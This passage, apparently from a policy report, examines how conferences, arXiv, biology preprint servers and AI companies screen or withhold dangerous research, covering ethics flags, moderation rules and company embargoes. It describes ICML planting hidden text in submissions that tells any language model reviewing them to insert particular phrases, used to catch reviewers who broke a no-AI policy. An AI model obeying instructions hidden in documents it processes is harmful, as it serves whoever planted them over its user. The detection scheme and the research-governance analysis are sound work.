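| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.37%) | 128 | 4 recommendations of rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.77%) | 396 | Not given |

The 2021 row leaves out a new track for datasets, where the chairs rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. For 2022, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 500 flags in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, but NeurIPS (2023) later gave the number as 474. Luccioni and her fellow chairs left the final decision on the four most serious papers to others and did not report the result.

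Figures for later years are harder to find. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions but does not give the number of ethics flags or ethical rejections.

Across 2020 and 2021, the main programme rejected five papers on ethical grounds, or about one in every 3,700 submissions. Ethics flags may also have influenced other decisions. In 2021 the committee accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. But some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, so the flags did not necessarily cause the lower acceptance rate.

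A low number of refusals could also mean that few authors submit dangerous work. To find out, specialists in biological and computer security would have to read a random sample of submissions and compare their judgements with the committee's.

### What do the flags concern?

Reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers in 2023 and could choose several areas of concern for each. They chose discrimination or bias for 122 papers, privacy and security for 91, inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms for 83, and inappropriate applications and impact for 76. The remaining concerns were research integrity, responsible research practice, legal compliance and breaches of the code.

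None of these areas covers only dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone attack computers or build a weapon. A reviewer worried about those might have chosen "inappropriate applications", which also covered human rights, or "privacy and security", which also covered consent. The totals therefore don't show how many flags concerned dangerous capabilities. The 2026 form separates "safety and security" from "data privacy, copyright, and consent", which would make a future count more useful.

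The chairs' examples suggest that dangerous capabilities were a small part of the ethics reviewers' work. In 2021 the common problems included fake images and voices, facial recognition, datasets that their creators had withdrawn, copyright, and poor treatment of the people paid to label data. Bengio and colleagues also mention papers on attacks against publicly deployed systems where the researchers had not properly warned those responsible for the systems. These papers are the closest parallel to the hazards of concern at security conferences.

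For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, covering 50 papers. Reviewers repeatedly raised bias, questionable datasets, privacy and surveillance. In two-thirds of the reviews, they recommended adding material, usually documentation or more discussion of a risk. They recommended removing anything in only 6%. These figures probably understate how severe reviewers could be, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers were private.

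Liu and colleagues also studied impact statements after they became optional, when about a third of accepted papers still had one. In a random sample of 231 statements, 14% mentioned malicious users, sometimes implying that the authors could do nothing about them. Another 8% said that theoretical work had no societal impact. In 11%, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 2% they had carried one out. One paper in the collection acknowledged that its method could aid the development of biochemical weapons. Authors can therefore disclose a danger in an impact statement and leave the rest of the paper unchanged.

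### How far do reviewers agree?

In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more overlap than random flagging would produce, which is fewer than one paper on average, but a paper flagged by one committee would usually not have been flagged by the other.

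The ethics reviewers were chosen for their expertise, but they also often disagreed with each other about whether a paper raised an ethical issue. The chairs' figures imply that, among the papers two of them read, both found an issue in 39%, they split on 26%, and both found none in about 35%, so many flags were mistaken.

The chairs also knew that they were missing papers. Late in the 2021 process they searched submissions for withdrawn datasets, surveillance and the generation of faces or voices, and found problems that no reviewer had flagged. The 2022 chairs ran a similar search. A search for terms linked to weapons or computer attacks could work the same way, though someone with the right knowledge would have to read the results.

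### ICLR, ICML and ACL

ICLR handles flagged papers much as NeurIPS does, but screens them first. In 2023 five programme chairs went through 190 flagged papers. They handled policy matters such as plagiarism themselves and sent harder ethical questions to an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 papers in detail. The chairs accepted five papers on condition that the authors addressed the committee's concerns. They accepted the others or rejected them on technical merit, so no paper was rejected on ethical grounds. The "Code of Ethics cases" that ICLR reported the following year concerned plagiarism, duplicate submissions and collusion between authors and reviewers.

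Because ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers, outsiders can track what happens to those papers afterward. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with ethics flags. The annual number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They then found later versions of 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn.

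In 217 of these papers, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they discussed it. In the remaining 76, or 17%, they had changed the research itself or related procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers, adding a safety evaluation or restricting access to data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

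The 17% figure may understate how often authors respond to valid flags, since an author who receives a mistaken one has no reason to change anything. If half of the 446 flags were unfounded, the 76 changed papers would be about a third of the rest. Nishi and colleagues may also have missed the strongest effects, because researchers who abandoned a project after a flag did not resubmit it. They interviewed only three authors, too few to explain the general pattern. Still, their comparison of papers gives little sign that a flag usually redirects research.

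They recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the concern again. NeurIPS had a similar rule in 2020, when it required authors to declare any rejection in the previous 12 months and summarise what they had changed. Its 2026 handbook instead tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, to protect the authors' anonymity. A confidential declaration to the chairs could preserve that anonymity.

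ICML also lets reviewers flag papers. The 2026 review form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, lists expertise in bias, privacy and security, legal compliance, research practice and research integrity. No option names dangerous capabilities, and the closest is "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", which gives human rights as its example.

ACL has more experience with over-flagging. Its North American conference, NAACL (2021), counted flags on 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8%. Many ACL conferences now use a common reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers before authors commit them to a conference. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained that a huge majority of the service's flags had no justification, and that others merely pointed out that a paper lacked an ethics section.

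Alikhani and Prabhakaran told reviewers that a paper does not need ethics review just because it uses data or human annotators, covers a sensitive topic, concerns medicine or law, or discusses ethics. They asked reviewers to look for specific problems, such as a risk of exploiting annotators or missing safeguards in work with a marginalised community. The service defines a substantial issue as one that increases the risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This definition reduces mistaken flags, but it could exempt a dangerous practice once enough researchers have adopted it.

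For the 2024 ACL conference, reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which the chairs thought 75 needed a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). About 20 papers dropped out before ethics review. The ethics committee recommended rejecting four papers. Only one of those went forward to ACL, which rejected it. Seven papers with major issues also went forward, and ACL accepted three of them.

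Attacks on language models were one of the committee's three main themes, so it saw some work that others could misuse. For such papers, it recommended coordinated disclosure to the affected companies rather than refusal.

### The 497 desk rejections at ICML

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models in 2026. Policy A forbade any use, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and ICML assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

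*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers enforced Policy A. They put hidden text in each submission telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then checked every flagged review. The organisers put the probability of wrongly accusing even one Policy A reviewer at 0.0001.

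ICML found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", whom authors had designated to review in connection with their own submissions. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. A desk rejection normally means refusal without full peer review, but some of these papers already had all their reviews.

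The papers were rejected because reviewers had broken a promise, not because of the papers' content. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge whether the reviews themselves were bad. Co-authors who may have known nothing about the broken promise were also penalised. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, reviewers who neglect their duties may have all their own submissions rejected "regardless of the merit".

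Other conferences have adopted similar penalties. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected papers in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS (2026) used software to detect AI-written text. It decided to desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and to request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. ICLR also announced desk rejections in 2026 for papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it.

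### Why do they seldom refuse dangerous work?

ICML gave up 497 submissions, some of them presumably good, to protect trust in its reviewing. These penalties rule out one possible explanation, that conferences are unwilling to lose good papers.

The volume of submissions partly explains the restraint. NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers for its main track in 2025. As at security conferences, the ethics reviewers depend largely on these busy reviewers to flag the right papers. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) notes that a closer ethics review can also delay decisions.

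The number of papers is a weaker explanation for what happens after reviewers flag one. If reviewers had flagged papers in 2025 at the 2023 rate, NeurIPS would have had about 810 to examine. With two ethics reviews per paper and five papers per ethics reviewer, it would have needed about 325 ethics reviewers, fewer than the 396 people who volunteered in 2023.

The ethics reviewers may not have the right knowledge. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination and bias, and 34 in privacy and security. NeurIPS did not list biosecurity as an area of expertise. The *PLOS ONE* committee that considered the horsepox paper, by contrast, knew the science well but consulted no outside security experts. A machine learning conference could easily recruit a few specialists in biological and computer security, but they would help only if reviewers sent them the right papers.

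Disagreement about harm is harder to overcome. NeurIPS observed in its 2023 guidelines that most papers describe general methods, whose effects often come from the combined progress of many papers. Refusing one small improvement to language models would hardly slow anyone down. Some ethics reviewers in Liu and colleagues' study argued similarly that reviewers should not penalize a paper for a problem common to its whole subfield. That is fair to the individual author, but if every committee reasons this way, nobody decides whether the subfield should continue. The H5N1 papers were easier to single out because each described a particular virus.

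Researchers also fear censorship. After NeurIPS rejected the four papers in 2020, Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, asked on Twitter, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" GeekWire reported on the heated public dispute his posts started. The blog Computational Complexity raised the worry more calmly, saying that a committee might refuse a paper because it disliked the question or the answer. Even if the rejections were justified, outsiders could not rule this out, because the chairs' summary did not give the reasons for each one. Publishing anonymised reasons would answer much of this objection.

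The organisers largely share the preference for openness. Luccioni and colleagues wanted to educate authors about harms and dual uses "rather than to impose penalties", and the 2023 guidelines say that ethics should "guide, not limit" discovery. This choice probably explains why refusals are rare better than the workload does. NeurIPS has had the authority to refuse harmful papers since 2020. It used it most in the first year, when ethics reviewers handled only 13 papers and their approval was supposed to be necessary.

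ICML could act on such a scale because its rule was precise, reviewers had accepted it in advance, and the organisers could check compliance without judging anyone's research. Most questions about dangerous work can't be settled by a rule like that, but coordinated disclosure can. A conference could require authors who attack a deployed system to state when they notified its owner and to show the chairs the correspondence in confidence. It could desk-reject papers whose authors had not done so. NeurIPS and ACL already recommend notification. Requiring it would protect the system's users, and no committee would have to agree on how much harm the paper might do. The requirement would not help with a method that makes models more capable in general, because there is no single owner to warn and no flaw to fix.

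## Does arXiv let machine learning papers bypass every gatekeeper?

arXiv lets machine learning researchers bypass peer review, but it has a gate of its own. Volunteer moderators can refuse a paper, and arXiv tightened its rules several times between October 2025 and May 2026. Those rules concern quality, honesty and relevance. arXiv also has the authority to refuse a paper because it is dangerous, but no public record shows that it has ever done so.

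### Publication before review

A journal that rejects an unpublished manuscript keeps it from readers, at least until another journal accepts it. A preprint reaches readers months before reviewers decide on it, so a conference that rejects the paper denies its authors prestige without keeping any information from readers.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek posted a paper on arXiv about R1, a language model trained to reason through problems. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. The journal's reviewers could ask for corrections and more detail, but anyone who wanted to copy the method could read about it months before the journal published it.

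Conferences allow researchers to post preprints before review. NeurIPS tells authors that a public preprint "will not result in rejection", even if it carries their names. It asks reviewers not to look for preprints and warns authors against advertising them aggressively. Its organisers want researchers to be able to share their work promptly and to have a public date that proves when they did it. The date matters because NeurIPS treats an arXiv paper like any other publication when it judges whether a later submission is new, so a researcher who waits for review before posting may lose credit to a rival who posts first.

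Many machine learning papers are on arXiv before a conference decides whether to accept them. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the 13,726 submissions to ICLR 2026 that received a decision. They found 37.8% on arXiv before reviewing began in October 2025, and another 13.4% appeared there before the decisions in January. The true share may be higher, because they matched papers by title and authors sometimes change titles. ICLR also publishes the complete review record of every submission, so rejection would not have hidden the other papers either.

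Rejected papers can also be influential. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 submissions to ICML 2023 for 16 months. Of the 22 that gathered more than 150 citations, seven had been rejected or withdrawn. Some of the seven may have come out at another conference, so preprints may not account for all their citations. Other papers never pass peer review anywhere. According to *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), only 77% of computer science preprints posted between 2008 and 2017 eventually reached a journal or conference.

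### How arXiv decides what to post

A newcomer to arXiv needs one endorsement from an established author in the same field. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the field, submitted between three months and five years earlier. arXiv asks them to confirm that the newcomer's paper suits the subject and not to endorse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. They do not have to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct.

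Until January 2026, most academics could skip endorsement because an email address from a recognised institution was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that arXiv ended this exemption on 21 January. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said that fraudulent submissions were increasing and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. An institutional address can still help. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may automatically endorse someone who has one and has also claimed authorship of a paper a colleague submitted.

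Researchers who have already posted in the same section of arXiv do not need an endorsement. The endorsement rule therefore has little effect on established AI laboratories, which are more likely than beginners to produce a dangerous advance.

Every submission then goes to moderators, who are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. Before arXiv announces a paper, they check that it is in the right category and would interest other scholars. They can decline it because it is unoriginal, plagiarised, badly written or not really research, among other reasons. arXiv stresses that this is not peer review.

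Authors can appeal arXiv's moderation decisions. *Appealing a moderation decision* explains that appellate moderators settle most cases within two weeks and that their decision is final. A section chair will look into complaints about procedure but is very unlikely to overrule a moderator's judgement of a paper's content. Authors do not receive detailed reasons. In some cases, arXiv will not consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper, so review again comes before publication.

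### The new rules of 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required surveys, which summarise earlier research, and position papers to be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before submission. A survey could be hazardous if it gathered scattered methods into one usable account. But a paper that presents a new method can still go straight to arXiv, so the rule mostly delays papers that contain no new discovery.

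In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, as saying that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence". His examples were references to nonexistent papers and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. Offenders lose access to arXiv for a year. After that, Dietterich wrote, a reputable peer-reviewed outlet must accept their papers before arXiv will take them.

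arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). He said that arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the condition after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through readers' complaints.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The Next Web points out that it will catch only the most careless offenders, not those who use a model to produce plausible but false claims. It would also miss a dangerous paper whose authors had checked their references. Like ICML's 497 desk rejections, the ban punishes authors for breaking a precise rule, not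 for the content of their research.

arXiv adopted all these measures as part of Cornell University. On 1 July 2026 it became an independent non-profit organisation with its own board and chief executive. An Editorial Advisory Council sets standards for moderation, so a rule about dangerous research would probably start there. Independence should make it easier for arXiv to raise money and improve its technology, which any additional screening would require.

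### May arXiv refuse a dangerous paper?

arXiv may refuse a paper because its content is dangerous. It can decline submissions "in its sole discretion", describes its published list of reasons as incomplete, and reserves the right to remove any content. However, the list does not mention danger, security or dual-use research. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022) noted the same omission and called it a possibly important gap, because arXiv also accepts papers in quantitative biology. A moderator who worried about a paper would have the power to act but no written standard to apply.

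No published policy, announcement or report describes arXiv refusing a paper because it was dangerous. Moderators keep submissions confidential, so an unreported case is possible.

arXiv treats a paper it has announced as part of the permanent scholarly record. It considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to license the paper. An author who realises a day later that the paper is dangerous therefore cannot insist on its removal, although arXiv could still choose to withdraw it.

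### How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen for harm

The main preprint servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, do screen papers for potential harm to people. bioRxiv staff first check that a submission is complete, reports new research and is not plagiarised. They reject step-by-step protocols that are not part of a research article. The rule is about article type, but it also keeps out some material that would make an experiment easier to copy.

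Volunteer scientists who lead their own research groups then mainly consider whether the paper is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. They refer doubtful cases to the staff, who can consult bioRxiv's founders and outside advisers. The process usually takes one or two days. bioRxiv (2022) said that about 5% of submissions failed to meet its criteria, but this figure covers every reason for refusal and does not show how many papers were dangerous.

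medRxiv is stricter because patients and doctors may act on what they read there. Health professionals examine its submissions, and authors must make declarations about ethics. Its criteria explicitly include dual-use research.

Both servers can tell authors that a paper would be "better after peer review". Richard Sever, who co-founded them, told the NSABB that papers on making pathogens more dangerous would fall into this category. The server can decline to publish such a paper before a journal has examined it, without having to decide that it should never appear.

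The COVID-19 pandemic made this harder to apply. medRxiv had declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it began to accept studies of the new coronavirus because doctors and scientists urgently needed them. The servers arranged for experts, including Marc Lipsitch and Arturo Casadevall, to advise on papers that worried the staff. Sever (2026), in *The Story behind the Science*, recalls that few problems arose. He was describing his own organisation, and neither server has published a count of dual-use refusals.

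| | arXiv | bioRxiv | medRxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens papers | Volunteer moderators, with staff support | Staff, then volunteer lead researchers | Staff and health professionals |
| Published criteria on harm | No mention of danger or dual use | Risks to health and biosecurity | Risks to patients or the public, including dual-use research |
| Known refusals because of dual-use danger | None documented | No separate figure | Some work on potential pandemic pathogens, number not given |

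The papers bioRxiv accepts give some idea of how strict it is. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* identified several there on engineering viruses and inferred that the standard was fairly permissive. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by searching 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms linked to dangerous biology, which turned up 2,361. They then used a language model to review the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent, and it flagged 232 as close to dual-use concerns.

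Many of the 232 flagged bioRxiv papers may have been ordinary public health research, so the flags should not be read as a count of bioRxiv's mistakes. Experts did not check the flags on a large scale, the model's scores varied between runs, and none of its 17 criteria met the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random arXiv papers for comparison, and these averaged almost zero. But most of the criteria described biological hazards, so this result is weak evidence about machine learning.

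### Could arXiv screen for danger too?

arXiv receives about 24,000 submissions in an average month and has recently often had more than 30,000. It has nearly 30 staff. Sigurðsson says that the number of papers held back for further checks has climbed even faster than the rejection rate, which puts a major strain on staff and moderators.

Even so, volume alone does not rule out a check for danger. Moderators already look at every paper. One extra question that took a minute per paper would add 400 hours of work a month, shared among all the moderators. Suppose that 10 of the 24,000 papers were dangerous, and that moderators caught eight of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Specialists would then have to examine about 248 papers, of which only one in 31 would be dangerous. At half an hour each, this would take 124 hours a month, less than one full-time job.

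These figures are invented, and the specialists' workload depends heavily on the error rate. If moderators wrongly flagged 10% of harmless papers, the specialists would face about 2,400 papers a month. Software could sort the papers first, but Sigurðsson warns that such tools take a lot of work to test and deploy, and soon go out of date.

The larger difficulty is deciding what to look for. A volunteer at bioRxiv can recognise a paper about making a virus spread more easily, but machine learning moderators would mostly see the general methods that conference ethics reviewers already struggle to judge, and would have much less time for each paper. arXiv would do better to start with a narrow category, such as working attacks on AI systems that the public uses, or models designed to help engineer pathogens.

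For these papers, arXiv could copy medRxiv and require peer review first. It already does this for surveys and position papers, so it would not need a new procedure. A conference would then see the paper before the public did, and its refusal would again keep the information from the public. The delay would be most useful for an attack on a deployed system, because the owner could fix the system before the paper appeared. It would achieve less for a pathogen model, because conferences very rarely refuse papers as dangerous, and the paper could be accepted and posted a few months later.

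### Where refused authors would go

After bioRxiv declined a paper over public health concerns, the biologists who wrote it posted it on arXiv. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* observes that authors have little reason to prefer one preprint server to another, since none carries the prestige of a leading journal. Dangerous papers may therefore go to lenient servers instead of strict ones.

The same article suggests that prominent preprint servers could agree on a common policy, since there are far fewer of them than journals. If one server flagged a paper, the others would decline to post it until it had passed peer review. This would prevent venue shopping among the servers that joined. But if one server flagged a paper by mistake, the others would turn it away too, so authors would need a better appeals process than arXiv now offers.

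Such an agreement could not cover personal websites, code hosts or companies' own sites. arXiv reminds people who fail to get an endorsement that they can post their articles on their own websites. An unknown student who did this would lose most of the readers that arXiv provides, but DeepSeek would have lost very few, because its model was attracting worldwide attention and it could expect other researchers to find the paper on its own site.

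## Do AI companies' internal reviews hold back dangerous research?

AI companies' internal reviews hold back papers, but they rarely stop the research behind them. A company can refuse to publish a method and still use it. Most publicly known refusals had more to do with competitors or the company's image than with danger to the public. Even so, an employer can keep a finished result from readers until someone else discovers it, a power that arXiv and the conferences don't use.

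### Publishing without an outside editor

AI companies publish much of their research themselves. A technical report describes how a model works and how well it performs. A system card, or model card, describes the safety tests a company ran on a model and the precautions it took. Shorter write-ups often appear as blog posts. No outside editor has to approve these, so the company decides what to include and when to publish.

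In 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of a breach of trust for publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as the report Google eventually released. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Nobody outside these companies could hold back their models until they supplied the missing information, as a journal can do with a paper.

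An employer nonetheless meets most of the five conditions for an effective gatekeeper. It controls the computers, models and salaries that its researchers need. Managers usually know about a project long before there is a paper. The company has clear authority to refuse, because employment contracts normally give it ownership of the work and forbid staff to reveal confidential information. The same contracts rule out venue shopping. After a refusal, David Evans could send the horsepox paper to another journal, but a company scientist who did the same could be fired and sued.

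The remaining condition is having a reason to refuse publication because the research is dangerous, and companies meet it least reliably. They have several other reasons to keep research private, and the same managers usually weigh those reasons together with the danger.

### GPT-2 and the first Google dispute

OpenAI made the best-known early decision to hold back a language model because of possible misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released bigger versions in stages while it watched for misuse. The full model came out that November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

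By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had already released their own version of the full model. Theirs was the same size, came out in August 2019, and was trained on about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's refusal had delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months. It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of misuse may mean that the staged release worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, which was the view of critics who accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

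Google's early reviews had a different purpose. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had introduced a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

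That same month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying. Google treated her reply as a resignation, but she says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had not left enough time for review.

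The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021 anyway. Employers have less control over projects that include outsiders, and Google could not withdraw the paper on behalf of its authors at the University of Washington.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

The *Financial Times* reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it much harder to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and an embargo of up to six months on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, according to a summary in joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that could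 help competitors or make its Gemini models look weak, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

DeepMind reportedly blocked one paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4 and another that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions both kinds of refusal, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* attributes the second to a wish not to appear "hostile".

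The company answered that it still published hundreds of papers a year. It said that under the new process, researchers learned early which work they could publish, so they wasted less effort. It also said it followed a responsible disclosure policy for security flaws, which gave other companies time to fix them.

DeepMind acknowledged the change in policy, so that part is well supported. The reasons for blocking particular papers are less certain, because they come from anonymous scientists, some of whom had left the company. If those scientists are right about the ChatGPT paper, the review may have made the public slightly less safe. Responsible disclosure justifies delaying a paper while the product's owner fixes the flaw, but a company that blocks a paper to avoid seeming hostile could keep the flaw secret from users forever.

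Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists use it widely. One scientist quoted by the *Financial Times* called a ban on publishing "a career killer".

DeepMind may have lost staff as a result. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites figures from the data company Zeki. In spring 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But the figures are weak evidence about the embargo's effect, because current and former employees mainly blamed other things, including large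 cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public.

### Unwelcome findings at OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Like the Google dispute, this one concerned unwelcome conclusions, and neither side claimed that readers could use the research to hurt anyone.

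A dispute at Anthropic concerned how much the company told the public about AI speeding up its research. In a public report on the risks of its models in August 2026, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that Anthropic showed to METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In that version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

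The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version had much less reason to suspect this. Anthropic's published statement was probably true, but the company made the result sound more reassuring by choosing which side of the estimate to stress.

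### Four reasons for keeping research private

Companies have withheld models and findings for at least four reasons. One is fear of misuse, which led OpenAI to hold back the full version of GPT-2 at first. Sherwood News reports that Anthropic, for the same reason, initially limited the full version of Claude Mythos 5, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, to trusted partners. Companies may also fear that their findings will speed up other AI developers, or want to keep trade secrets or protect their reputation.

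| Reason | Documented decision | Who gave this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 for nine months, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 | The companies |
| Speeding up other developers | Anthropic redacted evidence in a METR assessment in November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Trade secrecy | Google DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers for up to six months | Its current and former scientists |
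| Reputation | Google asked authors to soften criticism, and DeepMind blocked a comparison that embarrassed Gemini | Current and former staff |

The companies gave public safety reasons for withholding research, while reports of less flattering reasons came mostly from staff who talked to reporters. Counting official explanations would therefore exaggerate how often companies withheld research because they thought it was dangerous.

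A company can also have several motives for withholding information. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, training data or methods. It did not say which details it would have published if safety were its only concern. Some secrecy has no obvious link to safety. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies on what they disclose, and its *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no credit on the question of what it pays its main sources of licensed data.

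It is especially hard to tell whether a company is protecting trade secrets or trying not to speed up other developers, because it would hide the same facts for either reason. For example, a more efficient way to train models is commercially valuable partly because competitors don't have it. If the company believes that AI is advancing too fast, it can honestly describe keeping the method secret as a safety measure. Outsiders would have better evidence that safety was a motive if the company also withheld hazardous findings with no commercial value, or offered to share the method with competitors who agreed to slow down.

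### Two decisions in November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether to publish evidence of how fast they were improving their models. Both recognised that publishing it might help competitors. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence its evaluators had found most useful, while OpenAI published measurements it had previously kept private.

Anthropic let METR study its research for over eleven weeks, from August to October. Evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, benchmark scores and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure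 nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The public can check only part of this. One published measure combines many benchmarks and gives a speed-up of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The same method gives 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress (roughly, how much more a company gets from the same computing power), details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts, among other material. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

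On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. To measure the loss, researchers give the model N tokens of text that it has not seen before and calculate

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

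where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, and so on. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

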